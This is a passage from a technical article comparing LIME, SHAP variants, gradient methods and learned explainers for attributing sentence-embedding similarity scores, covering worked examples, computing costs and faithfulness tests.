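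A replacement token has a larger effect because it also changes the partly masked texts. With the replacement token (0.5, 0.5) from the earlier example, the Shapley values are 0.195, −0.200 and 0.005. Words 1 and 2 keep their signs, but word 3 loses nearly all its credit because it points in the same direction as the token that replaces it.

SHAP's text masker uses the tokenizer's mask token by default, or "..." if the tokenizer has none. For tabular data, SHAP commonly fills in a hidden feature with values from many background examples and averages the results. The text masker returns only one masked text, so there is no averaging, and the "expected value" the package reports is the score of one fully masked string. Anyone publishing SHAP values for a similarity score should publish this expected value too. Adding it to the attributions and comparing the total with a separately computed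 cosine also catches mistakes in the wrapper, such as a missing task prefix.

### KernelSHAP

The formula needs all 2ᴹ masked scores. KernelSHAP estimates the same values from a sample of masks by fitting a linear model, much as LIME does but with different weights. A mask that keeps s of the M words has the weight

w(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. KernelSHAP looks for the values φ₁, …, φ_M that minimize

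Σ w(|S|) (v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of φᵢ over the words in S)².

The weight formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text. KernelSHAP treats those two weights as infinite, so the fitted model must match both scores exactly. The intercept is therefore v(∅), and the φᵢ must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Lundberg and Lee showed that the solution is exactly the Shapley values when every mask is included.

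With three words, all six partial masks have the same weight, 1/3, so the fit is ordinary least squares with the sum of the coefficients fixed. It gives 0.569, −0.155 and 0.293, the same values as averaging over orders.

With 20 words, a mask that keeps or removes a single word has a weight of 0.05, while one that keeps ten has a weight of about one millionth. Together, the 184,756 masks that keep ten words make up only about 3 percent of the total weight. Single-word texts make up 15 percent, compared with less than 0.1 percent under LIME's default settings. KernelSHAP therefore relies much more than LIME on how the encoder handles near-empty texts, which may look very little like the sentences it was trained on.

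A common refinement, which Covert and Lee proposed in 2021, is to score masks in complementary pairs. If one mask keeps words 1 and 4 of a five-word text, its partner keeps words 2, 3 and 5. Shapley values depend only on the differences between complementary scores, v(S) − v(N∖S), so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out and adds no noise. If the score consisted only of single-word effects and joint effects of two words, a paired sample would give the exact Shapley values once it contained enough pairs to determine them.

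The three-word example also has a joint effect of all three words, so a paired sample of it does have some error. There are three pairs in all. KernelSHAP can find a solution from any two of them:

| Pairs scored | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2+3, 2 with 1+3 | 0.630 | −0.094 | 0.171 |
| 1 with 2+3, 3 with 1+2 | 0.630 | −0.276 | 0.354 |
| 2 with 1+3, 3 with 1+2 | 0.447 | −0.094 | 0.354 |
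| all three | 0.569 | −0.155 | 0.293 |

Every row has the right signs and puts the words in the right order, but individual values are off by as much as 0.12. Every row also adds up to 0.707, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual values are accurate.

### How the error depends on the number of masks

Randl and colleagues compare KernelSHAP with exact Shapley values on a different task. They measure how much each retrieved document contributes to the probability of each token in a language model's answer, rather than how much each word contributes to the similarity of two texts. They use 200 queries with five documents each. Five documents have only 32 subsets, so exact values are practical to compute.

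The estimates get much worse with few masks. To reduce the error without calling the model more often, Randl and colleagues score a fixed number of masks once, run KernelSHAP on many small random samples of them, and average the results. With 15 to 25 scored masks, averaging over 200 samples gives values significantly closer to the exact ones than plain KernelSHAP does. With 20 masks, 40 samples are enough for a significant improvement.

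Estimates from plain KernelSHAP with complementary pairs varied least over ten repetitions, but estimates from the averaged version with pairs were closest to the exact values. Similar results from several random seeds therefore don't guarantee a small error.

Errors in the values may not matter much if the user only needs to know which units are most important. Randl and colleagues check this with the removal test they used to compare replacement tokens, this time removing whole documents. KernelSHAP scores 0.65 with 10 masks, 0.69 with 15, 0.71 with 20 and 0.72 with 25, where higher is better. Exact Shapley values also score 0.72. Choosing masks in complementary pairs makes no visible difference on this test.

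These numbers are probably too optimistic for sentences. For five documents, ten masks are nearly a third of all possible masks. Randl and colleagues suggest ten masks per unit as a rule of thumb, which for a 20-word sentence means 200 masks out of more than a million. The error from sampling so few depends on how strongly the words interact, which varies between text pairs. If the score were purely additive, about as many masks as words would be enough. The generators also mostly either used a document or ignored it, so a few relevant documents scored well above the rest, and a rough estimate is enough to pick those out. Words in a sentence are harder to rank when many of them have small effects.

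Sampling can continue until the estimates settle, rather than stopping at a preset number of masks. The R package shapr, which also reweights paired samples to reduce variance, can do this. According to its *general usage* guide, sampling for a prediction stops when the standard deviation of every Shapley value is below 2 percent of the range of the values. In the three-word example the range is 0.724, so every standard deviation must be below about 0.014. The same rule would suit a similarity score, and reporting the standard deviations would show readers which differences between words are larger than the noise.

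### PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP reduces the number of masks by masking whole groups of tokens at once. It arranges the groups in a tree, joining neighbouring tokens into small groups and small groups into larger ones, with the whole text at the top.

Suppose the tree puts words 1 and 2 in one group and leaves word 3 by itself. The method first scores the empty text (0) and the full text (0.707), then scores each branch alone. Words 1 and 2 together score 0.707, and so does word 3. Word 3 therefore adds 0.707 when the group is absent and nothing when it is present, which averages to 0.354. The same calculation gives the group 0.354.

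The method then divides the group's credit between words 1 and 2, once with word 3 absent (0.854 and −0.146) and once with word 3 present (0.224 and −0.224). The averages are 0.539 for word 1 and −0.185 for word 2.

These are Owen values. Like Shapley values, they are averages over orders, but they include only orders in which the members of a group return one directly after another. This excludes two of the six orders in the table above, those in which word 3 returns between words 1 and 2. When groups are nested inside other groups, a stricter name, given in SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, is Winter values. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) applies Winter values to the SHAP library. The PartitionSHAP documentation uses the name Owen values throughout.

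The tree affects the result. If words 2 and 3 form the group, the values are 0.630, −0.185 and 0.262. According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values are the same for a linear model, so the differences come entirely from the joint effects of words.

Grouping helps when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces. Researchers commonly add up the pieces' values to get one for the whole word, as Randl and colleagues do with Integrated Gradients. With Shapley values, this total generally differs from the value the word would get as a single unit. If words 1 and 2 in the example were two pieces of one word, their Shapley values would add up to 0.414, but the undivided word would get 0.354. Their Owen values would add up to 0.354, provided the tree groups the two pieces together.

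According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook, the computation needed for exact Owen values on a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the computation for exact Shapley values doubles with every token. Even so, a long text can exceed the limit on model evaluations. In an older copy of SHAP's source code, *_partition.py* always splits the branch with the largest remaining effect first. When it reaches the limit, it leaves the remaining credit on the groups it has not yet split, then passes that credit down to their tokens. This part of a token's value doesn't show which token in the group was responsible.

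The limit in that copy is 500 evaluations. Following its steps gives 172 evaluations for a balanced tree of 16 tokens, including the empty and full texts, and 684 for one of 32 tokens. A sentence of about 20 words, split into 25 or 30 tokens, can be close to the limit, and a paragraph is well beyond it. Lopsided trees need more evaluations than balanced ones.

PartitionSHAP doesn't draw masks at random, so repeated runs normally give the same values. This stability doesn't indicate how close those values are to Shapley values, which are a different quantity.

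PartitionSHAP has a faster setting that scores each branch in only one context, for example only when its sibling is present. The older source divides the omitted joint effects among the group's tokens. If it divides them evenly, the tree with words 1 and 2 grouped gives 0.459, 0.012 and 0.236, and word 2 no longer appears to lower the score. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook contains an error message from an early build that hard-coded this setting. The later copy uses both contexts by default.

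| Variant | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, or KernelSHAP with all masks | 0.569 | −0.155 | 0.293 |
| PartitionSHAP, words 1 and 2 grouped | 0.539 | −0.185 | 0.354 |
| PartitionSHAP, words 2 and 3 grouped | 0.630 | −0.185 | 0.262 |
| PartitionSHAP, words 1 and 2 grouped, sibling always present | 0.459 | 0.012 | 0.236 |

All four rows add up to 0.707, and a paper could describe any of them as "SHAP values".

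### What the package runs on text

Most users call the package's general interface, `shap.Explainer`, and let it choose an algorithm. SHAP's current documentation says only that the "auto" option tries to make the best choice for the model and the masker. In the same older copy of the source, the code in *_explainer.py* makes "auto" select the partition algorithm for a text masker and a model with no specialized method. ferret, another library for explaining text models, also uses the partition algorithm by default and labels the results "Partition SHAP".

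The general interface does not list KernelSHAP among its algorithms, and users have to call it separately. A study that ran `shap.Explainer` on text with default settings therefore probably reported Owen values, even if it describes them as Shapley values.

The evaluation limit can be a number or "auto", but the current documentation doesn't give the number that "auto" stands for. The package is still changing (SHAP's *Release notes* date version 0.51.0 to March 2026, and 0.52.0 followed), so it is safer to set the limit explicitly and report it with the version. The partition explainer stores the number of evaluations it used, so a user can see whether it stopped at the limit.

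Explaining a similarity score with SHAP requires a custom function. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* notebook explains that the package can't infer a masker for such a function, so the user has to supply a tokenizer or a text masker. The notebook's function also converts class probabilities to log-odds before returning them. Anyone adapting it for cosine similarity should leave out that step, because log-odds are undefined for negative values.

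### Passing a text pair

The user can keep text A fixed by giving SHAP a function that takes one string and returns the cosine between its embedding and A's stored vector. SHAP then masks only text B.

The package also accepts functions with several inputs. The user passes a masker for each input, and the package returns separate values for each text. Lozano and colleagues use SHAP this way, with a function of two strings.

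Masking both texts changes the score from which the attributions start. If each fully masked text collapses to a single mask token, and both have the same prefix, the encoder receives the same string twice and the cosine is 1. The values for the two texts together then add up to the score minus 1, which can't be positive. For a pair with a similarity of 0.7, the total is −0.3, so even words that match well may get negative values. If A were fixed instead, and a fully masked B scored 0.2 against it, the values for B would add up to +0.5. When both texts are masked, the values for B's words also depend on which words of A are missing, and they no longer account on their own for the whole difference between the starting score and the final one.

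A third possibility is to join the texts into one string with a separator. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) does this to explain a T5 model that reads a question and a document together and scores the document's relevance. This is not a sentence-embedding model, and the analysis covers only nine cases. In a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the name "Henry" contributes +0.150 when the question is paired with his Wikipedia article and −0.280 when it is paired with a document about mitochondria.

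The separator also received positive values in the cases that the system classed as correct or ambiguous. Yalavarthi suggests that the model may have learned the format of its training data, but adds that such values are a common artefact of SHAP on transformers. A maskable separator would cause a more basic problem with an encoder, because the function has to split the string before it can encode the two texts, and it can't do that once SHAP has masked the separator.

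## What the two methods cost in computing time

LIME and SHAP spend nearly all their time running the encoder on altered texts. The time for one explanation is therefore about

T = t_A + K·c + r,

where t_A is the time to encode the fixed text A, K is the number of altered versions of text B, c is the time to encode one of them, and r covers everything else, mainly the regression in LIME or KernelSHAP.

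### What determines the cost

The encoding time c depends on the encoder's size and the length of the text. *PFLex*, by Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, gives operation counts for one pass through BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. A text of 10 words takes 1.02 billion operations, one of 20 words 1.87 billion and one of 30 words 2.72 billion. These figures fit a rate of 85 million operations per token, if each word is one token and every text has two extra marker tokens. BERT's 12 layers contain about 85 million weights, and each token passes through all of them. Attention adds a number of operations that grows with the square of the length, but at 200 tokens this is only about 4 percent of the total.

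The regression takes far less computation than encoding the texts. With 5,000 masks and 10 words, setting up the regression takes about half a million multiplications, while encoding the texts takes about 5 trillion operations. Running times that Randl and colleagues measured when attributing a language model's answers to documents are consistent with this. Their averaged version of KernelSHAP fits 200 regressions per explanation instead of one, yet its mean running time was 27.7 seconds, compared with 27.1 for the plain version.

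Users of LIME and KernelSHAP can choose the remaining factor, K. The official LIME code and ELI5 both default to 5,000 altered texts, a tutorial for the explanation library DIANNA uses 2,000, and Interpreto defaults to 100. An explanation described only as "LIME" can therefore take 50 times as much computation with one library's default settings as with another's. PartitionSHAP's K depends on its tree of tokens, up to the evaluation limit. Exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ masks for n words, so users cannot choose K.

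### Avoiding unnecessary work

Encoding the fixed text only once can save more than half the work. Suppose B is a 10-word query and A, the fixed text, is a 200-word document. A function that encodes both texts at every call processes 214 tokens per mask, including the markers. If it stores A's vector, it processes only 12, about one-eighteenth as many. A function that takes two strings, such as the one Lozano and colleagues pass to SHAP, encodes both at every call unless it stores their vectors, so it is easy to re-encode the fixed text by mistake. A reranker processes both texts together, so it can't save work this way.

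The altered versions of B don't depend on A either, so they can be encoded once and compared with many fixed texts. To explain why a query matched each of 100 documents, one can encode 5,000 altered queries once and compare them with 100 stored document vectors. Encoding them again for each document would take 500,000 encodings. With vectors of 768 numbers, the comparisons need about 384 million multiplications in total, which is less work than encoding one 10-word text. LIME and KernelSHAP can both reuse encodings this way as long as every run uses the same masks.

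Batching matters just as much, because a graphics processor (GPU) can encode many short texts at once in little more time than it needs for one. The function given to LIME or SHAP should pass the whole list of altered texts to the encoder instead of looping over them. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software pads the shorter ones. When LIME deletes words, the altered texts keep slightly less than half of them on average, but padding cancels much of the time this saves if long and short texts share a batch. Sorting the texts by length first prevents this.

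Some masks are also duplicates. For a sentence of 10 distinct words, LIME's default 5,000 texts include only about 947 different ones, so storing and reusing the scores avoids about four fifths of the encoder calls. The repeated rows still count in the regression, so the coefficients don't change. For 200 distinct words, there are fewer than 30 duplicates, so storing scores avoids almost no calls. Storing scores by altered text is better than storing them by mask, because different masks can produce the same string when SHAP collapses a run of masked tokens into one.

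Grouping tokens saves the most time on long texts, but unlike the other measures it changes the explanation, which then has one value per group instead of one per token. Randl and colleagues allow at most 63 groups, which lets their code store each mask as a 64-bit integer without using the sign bit. At ten masks per group, no text needs more than 630 masks.

### A 10-word sentence and a 200-word passage

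Suppose a BERT-sized encoder processes 20,000 tokens per second in batches, about a tenth of the rated peak speed of the RTX 3080 Ti, the graphics card that Lozano and colleagues used. Suppose also that every word is distinct and is one token, and that one token replaces each removed word, so all altered texts have the same length. Counting the two markers added to each text, a 10-word sentence takes 0.6 milliseconds to encode and a 200-word passage takes 10.1.

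| Procedure | Texts encoded, 10 words | Time | Texts encoded, 200 words | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 5,000 masks | 5,000 | 3 s | 5,000 | 51 s |
| LIME, 5,000 masks, no duplicates | about 947 | 0.6 s | about 4,970 | 50 s |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, ten masks per word | 100 | 0.06 s | 2,000 | 20 s |
| LIME or KernelSHAP, ten masks per group of four words | not grouped | – | 500 | 5 s |
| PartitionSHAP, limit of 500 | 76 | 0.05 s | 500 | 5 s |
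| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.6 s | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ years |

Computing exact Shapley values for the short sentence takes less computing time than running LIME with its default settings and no stored scores, and this holds for sentences of up to 12 words. If both methods remove words in the same way, the scores used for the Shapley values also give the coefficients that repeated runs of LIME approximate. A user who wants both explanations then needs to run the encoder only once on each mask.

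Exact values are infeasible to compute for single words in the passage but practical for larger units. Dividing the passage into ten blocks of 20 words brings the number of masks back to 1,024 and the time to about 10 seconds. Sentences would often be a natural choice of block.

If the number of masks is proportional to the number of words, computing time grows roughly with the square of the text's length, because a longer text needs more masks and each altered text takes longer to encode. The passage is 20 times as long as the sentence, but with ten masks per word it takes more than 300 times as long to explain.

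### Measured times on sentence pairs

Lozano and colleagues timed both methods on embedding similarity itself. Their main dataset has 1,000 sentence pairs, averaging just under 11 words per sentence. They also used 109 pairs from SemEval-2016, an earlier shared task on explaining similarity. They explained each pair in both directions, so the main dataset required 2,000 explanations and the smaller one 218. All runs used one RTX 3080 Ti.

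| Encoder and dataset | LIME, total minutes | SHAP, total minutes | LIME, seconds each | SHAP, seconds each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1,000 pairs | 1,018.70 | 44.47 | 31 | 1.3 | 23 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, 1,000 pairs | 1,981.81 | 216.00 | 59 | 6.5 | 9 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 109 pairs | 120.88 | 4.52 | 33 | 1.2 | 27 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, 109 pairs | 199.89 | 21.58 | 55 | 5.9 | 9 |

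LIME was much slower than SHAP in every case, and its longest run took 33 hours. SHAP's times may even include repeated work. It already returns values for both sentences, so swapping them and running it again may have been unnecessary.

Neither the paper nor Lozano and colleagues' project page gives the number of masks, so any explanation of the gap is an inference. The default settings could account for much of it. With those settings, LIME would score 5,000 texts, while PartitionSHAP would score about 172 for a 16-token sentence and at most 500 for a longer one. LIME would then encode 10 to 29 times as many texts, which is close to the measured ratios.

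The number of masks can't fully explain the difference in computing time between the two methods, though. If it did, moving to the larger encoder would slow both by the same factor. On the main dataset, LIME's time slightly less than doubled, while SHAP's rose almost fivefold.

If LIME did use 5,000 texts, it spent about 6 milliseconds on each with the smaller encoder, which has six layers, and 12 with the larger one, which has twelve. A GPU that receives one short text at a time is mostly idle, and its speed depends more on how many layers it runs in sequence than on how large they are. LIME's times are therefore what one would expect if the encoder received the texts one at a time or in very small batches. SHAP's fivefold increase doesn't fit this pattern and is closer to the ratio between the encoders' parameter counts (109 million and 22.7 million).

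Another method from the same experiments suggests that LIME could have run much faster. It replaces phrases in the second sentence with phrases of the same length from the first, then encodes each result. As the paper describes it, the method produces 385 altered texts from two 10-word sentences. With the larger encoder, it took 11.28 minutes for all 1,000 pairs, or 0.34 seconds per explanation. That is about 0.9 milliseconds per text, and at this speed LIME would need less than 5 seconds for 5,000 texts instead of 59. The paper's pseudocode appears to keep only one replacement for each position and length, which would leave 55 texts. Even with that count, LIME would take about half as long as it did.

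Running the encoder through a commercial service can take far more time than either explanation method adds. The same phrase-replacement method took 111.52 minutes with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 611.42 minutes with Google's text-embedding-004. Lozano and colleagues warn that these times vary with connection speeds and the providers' rate limits. 5,000 LIME texts would take about 4 minutes at the speed they got from Google's model, again assuming 385 texts per explanation.

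### Studies in which LIME is as fast or faster

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found the opposite order on tabular data, with SHAP slower than LIME by an even wider margin. They used an 80-core server to explain classifiers they had trained on simulated datasets. A SHAP explanation took about 30 seconds for one group of models and 90 seconds for another, while LIME took about 0.1 seconds. Over the whole project, SHAP needed 27.6 days of server time and LIME a little over an hour.

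The likely reason is that SHAP uses a set of background examples for tables but not for text. Wang and colleagues gave it 500 background rows. If SHAP tries every row for each mask, two masks require as many model evaluations as the 1,000 samples they used for LIME. Increasing the background to 2,000 rows did not make SHAP significantly better at recovering the known effects in their data.

LIME and KernelSHAP take nearly the same time when they use a similar number of masks. Randl and colleagues timed both on ten questions with ten documents each, where their rule of ten masks per document gives 100 masks per question. LIME averaged 28.7 seconds and KernelSHAP 27.1, and individual times ranged from about 18 to 45 seconds. These times include generating the answer as well as explaining it, and they come from a language model instead of an encoder. The same formula still applies, because both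 methods spend most of their time running the model.

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) reports a single time, 5.67 seconds, for explaining a BERT-type classifier's output on a short sentence with either LIME or SHAP at 256 masks. But when the two methods were used to prepare training data, LIME took about one hour per classifier and SHAP about three. The methods may have used different numbers of masks for that step, but the paper doesn't report them.

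These studies don't show that either method is inherently slower. For an encoder, the time depends on how many texts the method scores, how long they are and how efficiently the software batches them. Differences in these factors probably explain why SHAP was much faster in the sentence-pair experiments. Anyone comparing the methods' speed should therefore use the same masks, or the same number of masks, for both and report that number and the batch size.

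### Gradient methods

Integrated Gradients, which needs no masks, moves each token's input vector from its blank value to its real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the score responds at each step. Randl and colleagues use 100 steps. Each step needs a forward pass through the encoder and a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation, so one explanation takes roughly as much computation as encoding 300 texts.

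That number, 300, stays the same however many tokens the text has. At ten masks per word, LIME or KernelSHAP would need 2,000 texts for a 200-word passage but only 100 for a 10-word sentence, so gradients don't save time on short texts unless the user takes fewer steps.

Fewer steps make the total less accurate. Randl and colleagues tested two encoders. With 10 steps, the attributions for document tokens added up on average to 89 percent of the required total for one encoder and 77 percent for the other. With 100 steps, they added up to 99 and 98 percent. The attributions' faithfulness score hardly changed, so 10 steps may be enough for a user who only wants to know which tokens matter most.

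Gradient methods require access to the encoder's weights, so they can't be used with most commercial embedding services. They also measure something slightly different, because they rely on intermediate vectors that don't correspond to any real text, whereas a masked score comes from a string the encoder has processed. Randl and colleagues still prefer gradients when they are available, because the attributions come directly from the model's computation.

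### Learned explainers

A learned explainer uses a small neural network to predict attributions without masks. PLEX, which Rahulamathavan and colleagues built for classifiers, takes BERT's vector for a word and its vector for the summary token that the classifier reads. It passes both through the same two-layer network and uses the cosine of the two outputs as the word's score. Training adjusts the network so that this cosine matches the score that LIME or SHAP gave the word. Explaining a new sentence then requires only one pass through BERT.

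PLEX took 0.52 seconds to explain a short sentence, about 5 seconds less than LIME or SHAP with 256 masks. But each classifier needs its own PLEX network, which takes about six hours to train, plus one hour of LIME or three hours of SHAP to produce the training data. With LIME, this setup takes seven hours in total, so PLEX saves time overall only after about 4,900 explanations.

A better implementation of LIME might remove even that advantage. At the speed assumed in the worked example, encoding 256 altered versions of a 10-word sentence takes 0.15 seconds, less than PLEX takes. The saving would be larger for long texts or slow models.

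In *PLEX* and *PFLex*, which describe similar learned explainers, Rahulamathavan and colleagues argue that masking takes far more computation as sentences get longer, and in *PLEX* they call the growth exponential. Computation does grow exponentially for exact Shapley values, but not for LIME with a fixed number of masks. In *PFLex*, LIME's time rises from about 5 seconds for 10 words to 40.77 seconds for 30, while the learned explainer stays at about half a second. But the reported operation counts, 261 billion and 11,147 billion, imply that LIME used about 256 masks for the shorter sentence and 4,096 for the longer one. With the same number of masks for both, the longer sentence would need only 2.7 times as many operations, instead of 43.

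The faster approach also loses some accuracy. PLEX and LIME chose the same top word in nearly 80 percent of sentences, but their top two words overlapped by only 55 percent and their top three by about 50 percent. In a test of the *PFLex* system on emotion classification, removing LIME's top-ranked word reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93 to 19.77 percent. Removing the learned explainer's top word reduced it only to 34.20 percent, so that word was often less influential. Rahulamathavan and colleagues also acknowledge that training on LIME's scores may pass on LIME's biases.

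These systems would need changes to explain a similarity score. An encoder that averages its token vectors has no summary token, but the network could use the averaged vector instead. The network would also need the vector of text A, because the same word in B can raise B's similarity to one text and lower it to another. Rahulamathavan and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the accuracy of such a system on text pairs is unknown.

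A faster model can also learn to find the differences between two sentences directly. Lozano and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on sentences with the differing passages marked. It processed their 1,000 pairs in 1.23 minutes. But it doesn't use the sentence-embedding model, so its output can't explain why that model gave a pair its score.

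## Are the attributions faithful to the model?

If a word has a large positive attribution, removing it should lower the similarity score. The usual test of faithfulness removes words in the order of their attributions and records the score after each removal. It works for any method that ranks words and doesn't require anyone to judge which words ought to matter. LIME's R², by contrast, measures only how well the surrogate fits the model's scores on the masked sentences that LIME sampled.

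### The area between two removal curves

The test removes the words of each text in two separate runs. The first run starts with the word that has the highest attribution, so a good ranking should make the score fall early. The second starts with the lowest, so the score should stay high until the last few words are removed. The better the ranking, the larger the area between the two score curves. A random ranking gives the same curve in both directions on average, so the area is close to zero.

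Randl and colleagues call their version the area inside the perturbation curves (AIPC). For a query q and a passage d of n tokens, it is

AIPC = |∫ (g(q, d) − g(q, d₊ᵢ)) di| − |∫ (g(q, d) − g(q, d₋ᵢ)) di|,

where g is the similarity score and both integrals run from i = 0 to n. The passage d₊ᵢ has its i most important tokens masked, and d₋ᵢ has its i least important tokens masked. They rescale the result for each passage and average over all passages. They give the range as 0 to 1, but a ranking worse than random gets a negative value. The same idea appears under other names. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), on language models, calls it the area between perturbation curves.

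In the three-word example, LIME and SHAP both use the table of masked scores and rank word 1 first, word 3 second and word 2 last.

| Words removed | Most important first | Score | Least important first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.707 | – | 0.707 |
| 1 | word 1 | 0.447 | word 2 | 0.894 |
| 2 | words 1 and 3 | 0 | words 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | all | 0 | all | 0 |

If straight lines join the points, the first integral is 1.321. The second is −0.127, because the score is above its starting value for most of that run. The formula takes absolute values, so the AIPC is |1.321| − |−0.127| = 1.194, or 0.40 per word. The scores already range from 0 to 1, so they need no rescaling.

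Word 2 lowers the similarity, so it belongs last in the ranking, and removing it correctly raises the score. Because of the absolute values, the formula subtracts that rise as if it were an error. Without the absolute values, the result would be 1.447, or 0.48 per word. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses a signed area for the cosine between an image and a caption. That suits similarity scores better, because unrelated words often lower the similarity between two texts.

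### LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients on two retrievers

Quantitative tests of faithfulness on embedding models are recent. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) explained a retriever's scores with Integrated Gradients but examined only a small sample of queries by eye, because there was no standard measure.

Randl and colleagues tested two retrievers on 200 queries from MS MARCO, each with five random passages. The retrievers were DRAGON, which builds on BERT and has 110 million parameters, and Snowflake's Arctic Embed 2, which has 568 million. Both score a passage by the dot product of its vector and the query's. LIME and KernelSHAP each used ten masks per token, or ten per group of tokens if a passage had more than 63 tokens. Only the passages were masked. The table gives the mean AIPC with 95 percent confidence intervals.

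| Method | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 (0.49 to 0.51) | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76) |
| LIME | 0.49 (0.48 to 0.50) | 0.69 (0.67 to 0.70) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.48 (0.47 to 0.49) | 0.69 (0.67 to 0.70) |
| Attention gradient | 0.50 (0.49 to 0.51) | 0.64 (0.62 to 0.66) |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.12) | 0.23 (0.21 to 0.25) |
| Raw gradient | 0.21 (0.19 to 0.22) | −0.18 (−0.21 to −0.15) |
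| Random order | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.02) |

LIME and KernelSHAP both rank tokens far better than chance, and their scores are almost identical. The test distinguishes good rankings from bad ones, since the raw gradient does worse than a random order on Arctic Embed 2. So for passages like these, the choice between LIME and KernelSHAP matters little if the user wants a ranking and gives both the same number of masks. Their scores were also within 0.01 of each other when Randl and colleagues used them to rank whole documents by their effect on a language model's answer.

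The methods could still differ slightly. The intervals describe each method separately, although every method explained the same passages. Comparing the methods passage by passage would be more likely to detect a small difference, and would also show whether they tie on most passages or each does much better on some.

Integrated Gradients has a slight lead, but Randl and colleagues had chosen its blank token using the same measure on MS MARCO samples. With any of the other three choices they tried, it would have scored below LIME and KernelSHAP on both retrievers. They report no similar search for LIME or KernelSHAP. Grouping tokens may also have lowered the scores of those two methods. At least a quarter of the passages have 64 words or more, so LIME and KernelSHAP had to give neighbouring tokens in them a shared value, while the test masked one token at a time.

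The near-tie is much weaker evidence about short sentence pairs. The passages average 56 words, compared with 11 for the sentences that Lozano and colleagues used. Randl and colleagues left out the queries, which average 6.4 words, because masking one token of a short text can distort the meaning of the whole, whatever that token's importance. This concern applies almost equally to an 11-word sentence, although Randl and colleagues expect their results to carry over to queries because the method is the same.

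Retrieval may also be an easy case, because any reasonable method will find a few shared keywords when they account for much of the score. On PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, 99 percent of the query words appear among the top half of the attributed passage tokens for DRAGON, though only 30 percent do for Arctic Embed 2. Two sentences that share nearly all their words may differ only in a preposition or a negation. LIME and KernelSHAP could rank such words quite differently, and this experiment would not show it.

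### Size and sign

The removal test uses only the order of the attributions. In the three-word example, LIME gives word 3 a value of 0.130 and SHAP gives it 0.293, but both get the same AIPC because they rank the words the same way. The faster PartitionSHAP setting also gets this AIPC, even though it gives word 2 a value of +0.012 and adding that word never raises the similarity score. No ranking of the three words could get a higher AIPC, so a method can get the best possible result on this test and still give a word the wrong sign.

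*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* makes the same criticism of removal tests on images and proposes a measure that also accounts for the size of each attribution. Infidelity is another measure that accounts for size. It adds up the attributions of the removed words, compares the total with the actual change in the score, and averages the squared error over many masks. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity and three other measures to language models.

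Over the six partial masks of the three-word text, infidelity (lower is better) is 0.029 for LIME and 0.094 for SHAP. LIME has an advantage on this measure because its regression minimizes a similar squared error. LIME predicts the effect of removing one or two words better, but only SHAP's values add up to the full drop in similarity when all three are removed.

Some of the error is unavoidable. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. To match the single removals, both attributions must be 0, so they cannot add up to the drop of 1 when both features are removed.

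The signs of the attributions should be checked separately from their sizes, because readers use them to tell which words raise the similarity score and which lower it. A recent result gives some reason for caution, although it concerns a language model's internal features rather than words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed SHAP values for 116 of these features and then altered the features directly. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated modestly with the measured effects (0.26 with a linear model and 0.28 with a small neural network), but the signs showed no significant correlation in either case.

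A user can check the sign of a word's attribution with one extra encoding, by removing the word from the full text and seeing whether the similarity score moves the way the attribution suggests. A mismatch doesn't prove the attribution is wrong, since LIME and SHAP both average over many contexts, but it shows that the sign doesn't give the effect of deleting the word from the full text.

### Unusual texts and replacement tokens

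Halfway through a removal curve, the encoder receives a string with half its words missing. Its training data probably contained few such strings, so the score may fall because an important word is gone or because the remaining text is unusual. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that the drop for images came partly from the missing information and partly from the unnatural look of isolated pixels. Baniecki and colleagues raise the same concern about heavily masked captions, which become ambiguous.

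One reply is that the masked text needn't make sense to a person, because faithfulness concerns the encoder's behaviour, and the encoder still produces a vector for a broken sentence. This is a good answer if the user wants to know how the encoder responds to masks, but it is less convincing if they care about ordinary sentences, which the encoder may handle differently.

Comparing two curves helps too. Both runs mask the same number of tokens at each step, so any effect that depends only on how many are missing cancels out in a signed area. Effects that depend on which tokens are missing remain. For example, removing a verb may disturb a sentence more than removing an adjective, even if the two words contribute equally to the similarity. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a related problem for language models,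 where a removal test can unfairly penalize a method if its ranking leads to a different loss of information, and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

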